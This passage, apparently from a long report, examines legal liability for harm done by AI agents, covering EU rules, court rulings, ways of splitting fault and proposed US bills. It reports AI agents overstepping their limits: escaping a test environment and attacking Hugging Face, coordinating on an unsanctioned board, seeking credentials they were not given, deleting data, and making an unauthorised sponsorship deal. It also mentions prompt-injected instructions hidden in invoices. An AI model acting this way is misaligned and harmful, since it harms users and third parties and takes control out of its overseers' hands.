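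Contracts can't limit or exclude this liability to the injured person, so the vendors' caps of $100 or a year's fees would have no effect on a consumer's claim under the directive. Caps can still limit claims between companies, and they apply to losses the directive doesn't cover, as far as national law allows.

### How far national adoption has gone

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 8 December. A correction to the text changed that second date from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The law firm's late-summer survey found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted the rules and twelve other countries had draft laws. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

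In Germany, the Bundestag was due to vote on a bill to modernise product liability law on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reports that the bill passed that week. Januschewsky writes that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December.

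Delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Austria adopts the directive, an Austrian consumer would have to persuade a court to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible, or seek compensation from the state for the delay.

The starting date also leaves out agents already on sale, which remain under the 1985 rules. A substantial modification turns an existing product into a new one, so a large enough update might bring an older agent under the directive. A developer and an injured customer could easily disagree about whether replacing approval prompts with an automated check counts as substantial.

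### Rulings on who has to check

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) addressed the argument that people should verify what an AI tells them. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. Schneier recounts that it argued the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected that argument. It also saw no reason why the passenger should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't.

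A German case went further because the people harmed were third parties. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, had falsely linked publishers to subscription scams. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google. *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the court ruled this way because the summaries were in Google's own words, they made claims found in no source, and victims would otherwise have had no legal remedy. Google faces fines of up to 250,000 euros for each violation.

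The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users could check the summaries themselves. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, the court thought this argument undercut the feature by presenting it as largely untrustworthy. Google maintains that its summaries reflect information already on the web. The injunction is temporary, so the court's reasoning is less settled than it would be in a final judgment.

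The publishers couldn't make strangers check Google's summaries, just as the waiter couldn't make the practice read its approval prompts. The Munich ruling is therefore most useful when an outsider brings a claim and the vendor responds that the user had a duty to check. It is less useful if the practice sues over its own ledgers, because the practice chose the agent and knew which files mattered.

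In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal court did place the duty to check the AI's output on the user. It sanctioned lawyers for abandoning their role as gatekeepers after they filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers have a professional duty to verify what they file. A bookkeeper who lets an agent submit clients' tax returns might resemble those lawyers more than the airline passenger.

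All three cases concern statements, not actions by agents. A reader may have time to check a false statement before relying on it, but an agent in auto mode can delete a file before anyone sees the command, so "users can check" is a weaker defence. If a clear approval prompt appeared first, the defence is stronger than Google's, because the user could have stopped that particular act. OpenAI and Anthropic models have escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems, but *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, August 2026) found no settled answer on liability for agents' own acts.

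### Dividing a $100,000 loss

Suppose an agent deletes data, causing a $100,000 loss, and a US jury puts 50 per cent of the fault on the user, 30 per cent on the tool provider and 20 per cent on the agent developer. The user pays each vendor $200 a month, so a liability cap of twelve months' fees would be $2,400 per vendor. The table leaves out legal costs and applies only if the economic loss rule does not bar the claims.

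| Who sues and under what rule | Tool provider pays | Agent developer pays | Loss left with the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, comparative fault | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| User, where half the fault bars a claim | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| User, with a cap in the developer's contract only | $30,000 | $2,400 | $67,600 |
| User, with a cap in both contracts | $2,400 | $2,400 | $95,200 |
| Third party, several liability, insolvent user | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
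| Third party, joint liability, insolvent user | $60,000 | $40,000 | $0 |

The location of the lawsuit can matter as much as the facts. In California or Texas, a user who bears half the fault for a $100,000 loss could recover $50,000. In Georgia, where a claimant must be less than half to blame, the same user would get nothing. Virginia generally bars a negligence claim if the claimant was at fault at all. If the jury instead put 51 per cent of the fault on the user, recovery would fall to $49,000 in California and to nothing in Texas. One percentage point of fault would therefore reduce the Texas recovery by $50,000, although nobody can measure the blame for a careless click that precisely.

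A liability cap can override the jury's division of fault. With both contracts capped, the user recovers $4,800 even though the vendors caused half the loss, and the developer would owe no more if the jury found it 90 per cent at fault. Courts may refuse to apply a cap to deliberate harm or fraud, and in some states to gross negligence, but they would probably apply it to an ordinary mistake in a permission check.

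The third party has not agreed to any cap. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the insolvent user's $50,000 goes unpaid. Under joint liability, the third party can collect the full $100,000 from either vendor. The last row assumes that the vendors split the user's unpaid share in proportion to their own fault, three to two. If the law doesn't redistribute that share, the vendor that paid first bears it. In that case, a tool provider that was only 30 per cent at fault but paid everything could recover $20,000 from the developer and would bear the remaining $80,000.

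Some states also combine the two rules. California applies joint liability to economic losses, such as the cost of rebuilding records, but applies several liability to noneconomic losses, such as emotional distress. Texas generally applies joint liability only to a defendant with more than half the fault, so each vendor here would owe only its own share.

If the user is solvent, an indemnity can make it bear shares of the loss that the jury assigned to others. A user that had promised to cover the developer's losses from third parties' claims would pay its own $50,000 and reimburse the developer's $20,000. If it had also made a similar promise to the tool provider, it would bear the full $100,000.

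An EU consumer with a covered loss of the same size would be better placed. If both vendors had supplied defective products that caused the damage, and the court halved the award for the consumer's own fault, the consumer could collect the remaining $50,000 from either vendor, whatever their contracts said.

### Who holds the logs

A court can assign those percentages only if someone can reconstruct what happened. No single party normally has every record it would need.

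| Record | Who is likely to hold it | What it could help prove |
|---|---|---|
| The request and permission settings | User and agent developer | What the user authorised |
| The approval prompt and the answer | Agent developer, or the user's computer | Whether the user could see the danger |
| The automated check's decision | Agent developer | Whether a safeguard failed |
| The model version and its test results | Model developer | Whether an update or known weakness contributed |
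| The deletion request and credential | Tool provider | Which command arrived, and with what authority |

Yao would treat the log of the exchange between user and agent as the main evidence, because it can show where the agent left the authorised task. In the bookkeeper's case, the log might show that the agent classed files as duplicates whenever they had the same name. Running the agent again is a poor substitute, since it may act differently.

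More complicated agents leave records that are harder to follow. In Farrar (2026), *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that divides a task among thousands of subagents, so no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Even a complete log might then be of little use to an ordinary claimant without an expert to interpret it.

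In US federal courts, each side can demand relevant records from the other during discovery, if the request is proportionate to the case. Each side can also subpoena records from companies it hasn't sued, so a practice suing only the developer could still subpoena the storage company's logs. Discovery normally starts only after the lawsuit does, and it may cost too much to justify for a claim that a contract caps at $2,400.

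Routine deletion may also destroy the session logs. A company must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, so it may have broken no rule if it automatically erased the logs before anyone complained. If it carelessly lost them after that duty began, a federal judge can order measures to repair the disadvantage to the other side. But the judge can tell jurors to assume the missing logs were unfavorable to the company only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. The practice should therefore write to its vendors as soon as it discovers the harm and ask them to keep the logs.

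The EU directive gives claimants more help obtaining evidence. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can require the defendant to present that evidence in an understandable form, which could mean a readable timeline instead of raw logs. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that this goes beyond its existing disclosure rules.

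Courts presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence or if the product lacks logging that safety law requires. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. Defendants can rebut these presumptions and can demand relevant records from the claimant, which might include the settings the claimant had changed.

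The European Parliament and Council left disclosure by third parties to national law. A consumer who sues only the agent developer may therefore need a separate national procedure to get the storage company's logs. The bookkeeping practice can't use the directive's disclosure rules or presumptions for its ledgers, because professional data falls outside the directive.

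## Proposed rules for agent deployments compared

Present law deals poorly with cases where an agent does serious damage that nobody intended and nobody can prove was careless. Most proposals to change these rules respond to this weakness. In a prominent example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluation group METR investigated and found that about 700 agents carried out the attack and more than 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate it.

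An attack on that scale is very different from the deletion of a bookkeeper's ledgers. Several of the bills reflect this by doing more for strangers whom an agent attacks than for customers whose own agent makes a mistake. None of the federal proposals below had become law by early December 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in early January.

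### Existing liability law instead of new rules

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability laws work better than new rules.

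A court can examine a harm that has already happened, while a regulator has to predict which safeguards will work. Liability also leaves the developer, which knows its product best, free to find the cheapest precaution. Existing law can adapt, too. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes legal scholar Herbosch's proposal to treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, which would let courts apply strict liability without a new statute.

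But lawsuits deter harm only if they can succeed. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, as saying that "no one could be liable under current law" for some acts that would be criminal if a person did them. The liability caps and the economic loss rule hinder lawsuits over smaller losses like the bookkeeping practice's. Ohm praised the common law but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

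Other federal proposals conflict with Bessent's principle. The Fulcrum summarises a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability rules. A stranger who hides an instruction in an invoice is arguably misusing the agent, so a broad reading would excuse the developer when the waiter's bank details leak. By contrast, the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

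The White House has also used persuasion. On 29 September it announced that AI executives had signed a commitment to safety values, which President Trump called "morally binding". Stanciuc reports that in October its new Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that it expected them to disclose incidents without delay and repair any damage. An injured person can't sue a company for breaking a moral commitment, but the demand to repair damage could help victims if the government enforces it.

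### Strict liability for developers

On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that the bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue. The waiter would no longer have to prove that the developer was careless, only that its agent caused the leak. The practice is a customer, so any claim over its own ledgers might still depend on the vendor's terms.

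Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* makes the fullest scholarly case for strict liability. It starts from a rule that already covers blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. These activities are uncommon and can cause great harm even when done carefully, so whoever chooses to do them pays for the damage. Weil puts frontier AI development in the same class. Desai's *‘Strict liability’* argues that the rule would move risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit. The rule would also make the price of agents reflect harm to strangers, as in Shavell's model.

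Weil's boldest idea concerns disasters so large that no company could pay for them. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, describes a change to tort law that would let people sue over events that were "nearly catastrophic". The instrument is punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. To make a developer face the whole risk it created, a court could set them at

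expected harm that nobody could collect ÷ probability of a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit

Suppose a decision to release a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster and a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident of the same kind. The expected disaster cost is $1 billion, so the punitive award after a smaller accident would be $10 billion. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000, the award would be $100 million. Experts could easily disagree that much about the chance of disaster, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between their estimates. The idea also has little bearing on everyday losses, such as a deleted ledger, because they are seldom near misses for a catastrophe.

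In July, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill that applies strict liability only to catastrophes. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure or $1 billion in property damage, in one event or over any 12 months. The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by saying its model acted on its own.

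The practice's $20,000 loss is 1/50,000 of that threshold. But the 12-month rule could matter if one faulty model update deleted records at 50,000 such firms and a court counted the records as property. The proposal would exempt end users, tool providers and deployers, and would void contracts that made them indemnify the model developer. A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those involving modified versions.

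For smaller harms, the institute offers a second model bill, based on product liability (Future of Life Institute, 2026). It treats the frontier developer as the manufacturer unless someone else has altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Distributors and deployers could also be jointly and severally liable, with shares based on what each contributed. The bookkeeping practice might therefore be a defendant under this bill, even though the first one exempts it.

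Critics of liability rules worry most about innovation and small companies. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argued that a patchwork of state rules would disadvantage smaller developers and that AI norms are too new for tort law. Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that blocking state rules would leave a vacuum. A size threshold like the institute's also spares small model developers, but leaves their victims under present law. Ramakrishnan, also writing on foundation model developers, gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main cause of action.

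Strict liability has a different weakness when the claimant is a customer, because the customer's own choices can increase the loss. The size of the practice's loss depended heavily on its master key and its lack of a backup, which the developer couldn't control. Unless the final CLAIM text reduces awards for such choices, careful customers would pay higher prices to cover careless customers' losses. The case for strict liability is much stronger for the waiter, who made no such choices.

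### A duty to limit hacking

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, propose a narrower rule in the AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that they had introduced the bill, though Roll Call that morning still called Hawley's legislation "upcoming". *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a detailed account published in Taiwan, describes the bill as an amendment to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law.

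A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable safeguards against hacking. An operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause hacking damage. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

This would fix the problem of intent without making developers pay for every accident. It would also judge each party on what it controls, with the developer judged on the agent's design and the operator on how it used the agent. Hawley compared agents to any other product made "in a reckless kind of way".

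The condition about knowledge may rule out few cases, however, because any developer of a strong coding agent knows that it can find and exploit flaws in software. Nearly every case would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which courts have hardly begun to define. They could work that out case by case in civil suits, as they do with other products, but in a criminal case an executive could go to prison for falling short of a standard that no court had yet set. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were concerned more generally that new rules would help China catch up.

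The bill would also not cover most of the losses in the earlier examples. The bookkeeper's agent deleted files with a key the owner had given it, which people would not normally call hacking. PocketOS is a closer case because the agent went looking for a token it had not been given, but both the token and the database belonged to PocketOS.

### Unintended actions against third parties

The SAFE AI Act is broader because it covers more than hacking. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. On 4 December it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures, including putting government evaluators inside AI companies, would take 18 months to start.

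Supporters of this rule can say that it targets the cases that current law handles worst, where a stranger is hurt and no human intended the harm. It also leaves vendors and their customers free to divide their own losses by contract, which makes it easier for businesses to accept than general strict liability.

Much depends on how "unintended" is interpreted. When an attacker's hidden instruction makes the agent publish the payroll folder, the attacker intends this but the developer and the bookkeeper do not. If the attacker's intention counts, the developer avoids liability in one of the most common kinds of attack. In the case of the restaurant's missed tax deadline, the owner intended the agent to delete files, though not those files, so a developer could argue that the action was intended and only its effect was not. A definition that asked whether the user had knowingly authorised the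 harmful action would settle both cases in the victims' favour, but it would require courts to decide what users had authorised.

### Finding where the agent left the task

Yao's test draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explained intentional action through plans that people hold over time and coordinate with others. Yao argues that users supervise an agent less because it behaves as if it shared plans with them, but doesn't claim that it actually does.

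| Type of interaction | Who decides what | Nearest existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool | The user controls each step | Product defects and failure to warn |
| Agent follows the user's goal | The user sets the goal, the agent picks the method | Independent contractors |
| User follows the agent's advice | The agent recommends, the user acts | Malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
| Autonomous drift | The agent changes course without checking | Employees who abandon their task, and strict product liability |

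The types apply to stages of an interaction, so one incident can involve several types. Yao's example is an OpenClaw-style coding agent whose operator let it contribute to software projects and write a blog with little supervision. After a maintainer rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack on him. The operator had authorised blogging in general but reportedly never reviewed that post.

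Under this test, the difficult step in the Davos case is the 24,000-franc sponsorship. The man had asked for a speaking slot or meetings, so contacting people connected with the event was part of the task, and negotiating with a Swiss businessman probably was too. Yao accepts that permission for "broad outreach" could support either answer on the sponsorship, and asks whether a major payment was part of a plan the man shared or something the agent chose without consulting him. The man was asleep when the agent agreed to it. On the reported facts, the agent went outside the task when it made that commitment, and responsibility from then on should shift towards the developer.

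The developer wouldn't necessarily owe the man the nearly 4,000 euros he paid. That money got him into an event he had wanted to attend, so only part of it, if any, was a loss. The test also gives little guidance on the organisers, who thought they had a sponsor. If the deal binds nobody, they bear the loss of that sponsorship themselves.

Courts could use Yao's test without waiting for Congress, and it replaces a vague argument about blame with a search for one point in a log. The test comes with a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers, which covers checking constraints, disclosing uncertainty, confirming plans with the user and keeping records that investigators can use.

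That standard could backfire, because confirmation keeps an action inside the shared plan. A developer could protect itself by asking for approval more often, but people readily approve dangerous actions after dozens of prompts. If the man had woken to 50 requests from Davos and tapped "yes" to all of them, the log would be evidence of a shared plan. A court would need to ask whether the approval was meaningful, not only whether it was logged.

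### Tracing fault through the software

Some chains of events are too complex to trace to a single point of departure. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks one agent for a report on market trends. That agent creates several more, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user never asked for copying, and the agents can't be defendants.

Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use an AI agent's observable features as stand-ins for the mental states that law normally looks for in people. The agent's pursuit of goals stands in for intent, its predictive processing for foresight and its safety architecture for the standard of care. They then place those features on a graph of everyone involved, including developers, firms that adapted the model, deployers and users, and trace the fault back to the humans. They call this a legal fiction,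 like the one that lets a company be sued, but it gives AI no legal personality.

In the bookkeeper's case, the first question would be whether the agent was built to pursue lower storage costs at the expense of other things. The second would be whether its processing took account of the dates on the ledgers, some of which had changed that week. The third would be what was in place to stop a bad plan from leading to a deletion. The graph would then connect the owner's vague request, the master key, the permission check and the storage company's lack of an undo period to the loss.

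The method helps with large cases, where lawyers might otherwise overlook a party. For a $20,000 claim, obtaining the records and paying an expert to read them would probably cost more than the claim is worth. The stand-ins are also imperfect, because evidence that an agent predicted a deletion would break something isn't evidence that its developer had considered the risk. And a graph can show that four parties contributed without settling whether the owner's share is 20 or 60 per cent.

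### Making the deployer answer

Another proposal, from Schneier and Nathan Sanders, is that the law should treat AI agents as agents "of the person or organization that deploys them" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The argument from control is a good one for businesses. The practice decided to use an agent and chose the task, the key and the folders. Its clients know whom to sue, and the practice can then choose safer vendors, buy insurance or try to recover its losses from whoever supplied a faulty part. A court could judge the agent's act by the standard it would apply to an employee's, so the victim wouldn't have to explain how the model works.

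A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would protect AI developers from some civil liability while leaving licensed professionals "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make", NBC News reported. Developers would lose the protection if they acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct. A doctor or an accountant can check a recommendation against professional knowledge before acting on it, but that is much harder when an agent acts first.

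The word "agent" also suggests that the software is more like an employee than it is. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that a model's trainer, the host, the application developer and the user all shape what the software does, so it doesn't have the single principal that agency law assumes. Liability can't deter the software itself either. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual remedies, incentives and monitoring, will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed. A rule that makes users pay and trusts them to supervise depends on those remedies. The rule also leaves the waiter with nothing if the practice is insolvent, and it gives the developer a reason to improve the agent only if customers can tell a safe agent from an unsafe one.

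The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 product-liability bill, would reverse the order of liability. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that deployers would be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes but could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer was available and solvent. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* text also includes a provision on "unconscionable liability limitations", which might restrict the liability caps in vendors' contracts. A user who deploys an agent would then be liable mainly when the victim can't collect from the developer.

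### Protection for safe defaults

A legislature could also protect vendors whose agents ship with a sandbox switched on, narrow credentials, a tested automated check and usable logs. The law might cap these vendors' liability or presume that they had taken reasonable care. A customer who loosened the default settings would bear more of any resulting loss, and a vendor that shipped permissive defaults would get no protection.

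Parts of this exist in other proposals. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) discusses immunity for companies that accept audits and disclosure, alongside fault-based liability and quick relief for victims. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July as S. 5051, could supply a certificate. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes a Federal Trade Commission registry of sellers with certified privacy and security protections.

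Rules should reward safe default settings because many people keep the defaults, as Google found when it turned on two-step login automatically. Protected status would also give small developers a standard they could meet without guessing how a jury would rule. A free project such as OpenClaw has no revenue to pay insurance premiums or judgments, but it could qualify by changing its settings.

The problem is that somebody has to define what counts as safe, and that definition can become outdated. A standard drafted in June 2026 might well have required the agent to ask before running shell commands, as Claude Code then did. Two months later, Anthropic's tester study showed that its automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people answering such prompts did. Under that standard, a vendor would have kept its protection by continuing to ask but might have lost it by switching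 to the better safeguard. Tying protection to measured results would help. For example, the rule could require a vendor to stop a set share of dangerous commands in an independent test that changes every few months. Developers would then train for the test, but that is a smaller problem than certifying a safeguard that seldom works.

Protection from liability also takes a claim away from someone who was harmed. If it covers claims by people who aren't customers, the waiter has one fewer party to sue because of a certificate the waiter never saw. Limiting the protection to customers' claims would avoid this, and customers at least get the safer defaults in exchange.

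### A payment-style split

Under a different design, based on the UK's rule for scam victims, the companies would pay most of a loss in fixed proportions and the victim would bear a small share. If the user's share were $250 and the agent developer and tool provider split the rest equally, each company would pay $9,875 of the practice's $20,000 loss. The user would lose this protection only through gross negligence, and a cap on each claim would keep the companies' exposure insurable.

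This rule is attractive because it is fast and simple. The practice would not have to hire an expert or prove which company's safeguard failed, and both companies would benefit from preventing the next loss. Claims too small for a lawsuit, such as one for a mistaken $2,000 purchase, would become worth making. However, the fixed share would weigh more heavily on people with small losses, since it is about 1 per cent of the practice's loss but half of $500 worth of family photos.

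Agent errors are harder to define than fraud. A bank can usually establish that a payment went to a criminal, but this scheme's administrator would have to decide whether deleting a file was a mistake or what the user had asked for. Users who regretted an instruction could claim that the result was an agent error. Fixed shares would also weaken each company's incentive to take precautions, because it would gain less than half of what they saved.

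Tool providers would have the strongest grounds to object. UK banks belong to a payment system with common rules, but a storage company may never have agreed to deal with a particular agent. If the company already keeps deleted files for 30 days and the practice failed to notice the loss in time, making the company pay half seems hard to justify. The scheme could reduce the share paid by a provider with a long undo period or a developer with a good automated check, but each reduction would bring back some of the argument about fault that the split was meant to avoid.

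### The proposals side by side

"Open" in the table means the public descriptions of a proposal don't settle the point. The last two rows follow the designs sketched above.

| Proposal | Who pays first | What user fault changes | Tool providers and free software | Third parties | What a claimant must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law only | Any party proved at fault, subject to caps | Reduces or bars recovery | Liable for their own fault | Can sue, but often not for purely financial loss | Carelessness or a defect, and causation |
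| CLAIM Act draft | Developer | Open | Open | Main beneficiaries | That the agent caused the harm |
| Future of Life Institute, strict liability | Frontier model developer | Users are exempt | Tool providers exempt, open weights covered for five years | Protected against catastrophes only | Catastrophic harm caused by the model |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developer or operator | A reckless operator becomes liable | Open | Protected against hacking | Poor safeguards and knowledge of the risk, or reckless use |
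| SAFE AI Act draft | Developer | Open | Open | Protected | That the action was unintended |
| Yao's test | User within the task, developer after drift | Real approval keeps the loss with the user | Secondary to the user–developer split | Can use the log to find a defendant | The interaction log |
| Operational agency | Whoever the graph leads to | Adds to the user's share | Can appear on the graph | Depends on the underlying claim | Design records, logs and probably an expert |
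| Deployer liability | User | Little, since the user already pays | Pay only if the user can recover from them | One clear defendant, who may be insolvent | An act that would be wrongful in an employee |
| Protected status | User if the vendor qualifies, otherwise vendor | Loosened settings move loss to the user | Both can qualify | Protected only if their claims are left out | Which defaults were in force |
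| Payment-style split | Developer and tool provider equally | Nothing short of gross negligence | Tool provider pays half, free projects need a fund or exemption | Protected if the scheme includes them | An agent error and its cost |

### Differences that turn on how users behave

Some of these disagreements would shrink if more were known about how users behave. Deployer liability works better if the threat of paying for harm makes deployers take precautions. The evidence on approval prompts is discouraging, since developers who knew of security problems reviewed actions no more closely than others. The evidence on securing the host is slightly better, since Cleo's customers upgraded quickly once attacks began. Researchers could test the effect of liability by telling two groups of small firms different things about who pays for an agent's mistakes, then comparing how many in each group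 set up restricted keys.

Strict liability and the payment-style split raise the opposite worry, that people will be careless when somebody else pays. The UK's experience is somewhat reassuring about scam victims, but it doesn't show whether users would spend ten hours setting up a restricted key. If many would skip that work, the case for reducing their compensation is stronger.

How much harm protected status prevents depends on how many customers keep the safe settings. Suppose safe defaults cut the expected yearly loss per customer from $200 to $40. If a share *f* of customers switch them off, the average loss is $40 + $160*f*. If a quarter do so, the average is $80, and the scheme still prevents most of the harm. It rises to $160 if three-quarters do, yet the vendor keeps its protection. This is a realistic possibility, since many Claude Code users already switch off permission checks.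 How many customers switch off the safe settings would partly depend on how often those settings interfered with their work.

Yao's test depends instead on whether users understand a major step when an agent rarely asks for confirmation and does so clearly. Confirmation is a fair basis for assigning the risk if they do, but a weak one if they approve a 24,000-franc sponsorship as readily as a file edit.

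### Differences of value

Negligence law and strict liability differ on whether the waiter should bear a loss when everyone involved was careful, and better data wouldn't settle the disagreement. Negligence law leaves the loss with the waiter on the principle that people have to put up with some accidents, while strict liability rests on the principle that those who profit from an activity should compensate the people it harms.

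Evidence also cannot settle whether customers should share losses. If a single price covers everyone's accidents, a person who uses an agent to sort holiday photos helps pay for the risks of a person who uses one for bookkeeping. Some people will see this as ordinary insurance and others as a subsidy for carelessness. Evidence cannot settle how far volunteers who give software away should be responsible for what strangers do with it either, though it can show how much harm would go uncompensated if volunteers were exempt.

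Finally, the proposals differ on punishment. Murphy wants executives to face prison because "hacking is a crime" for everyone else, while the payment-style split applies regardless of who was to blame. A country could combine quick compensation for victims with prosecution for the worst conduct, but it would still have to decide whether a developer that has paid for all the harm it caused has done enough.
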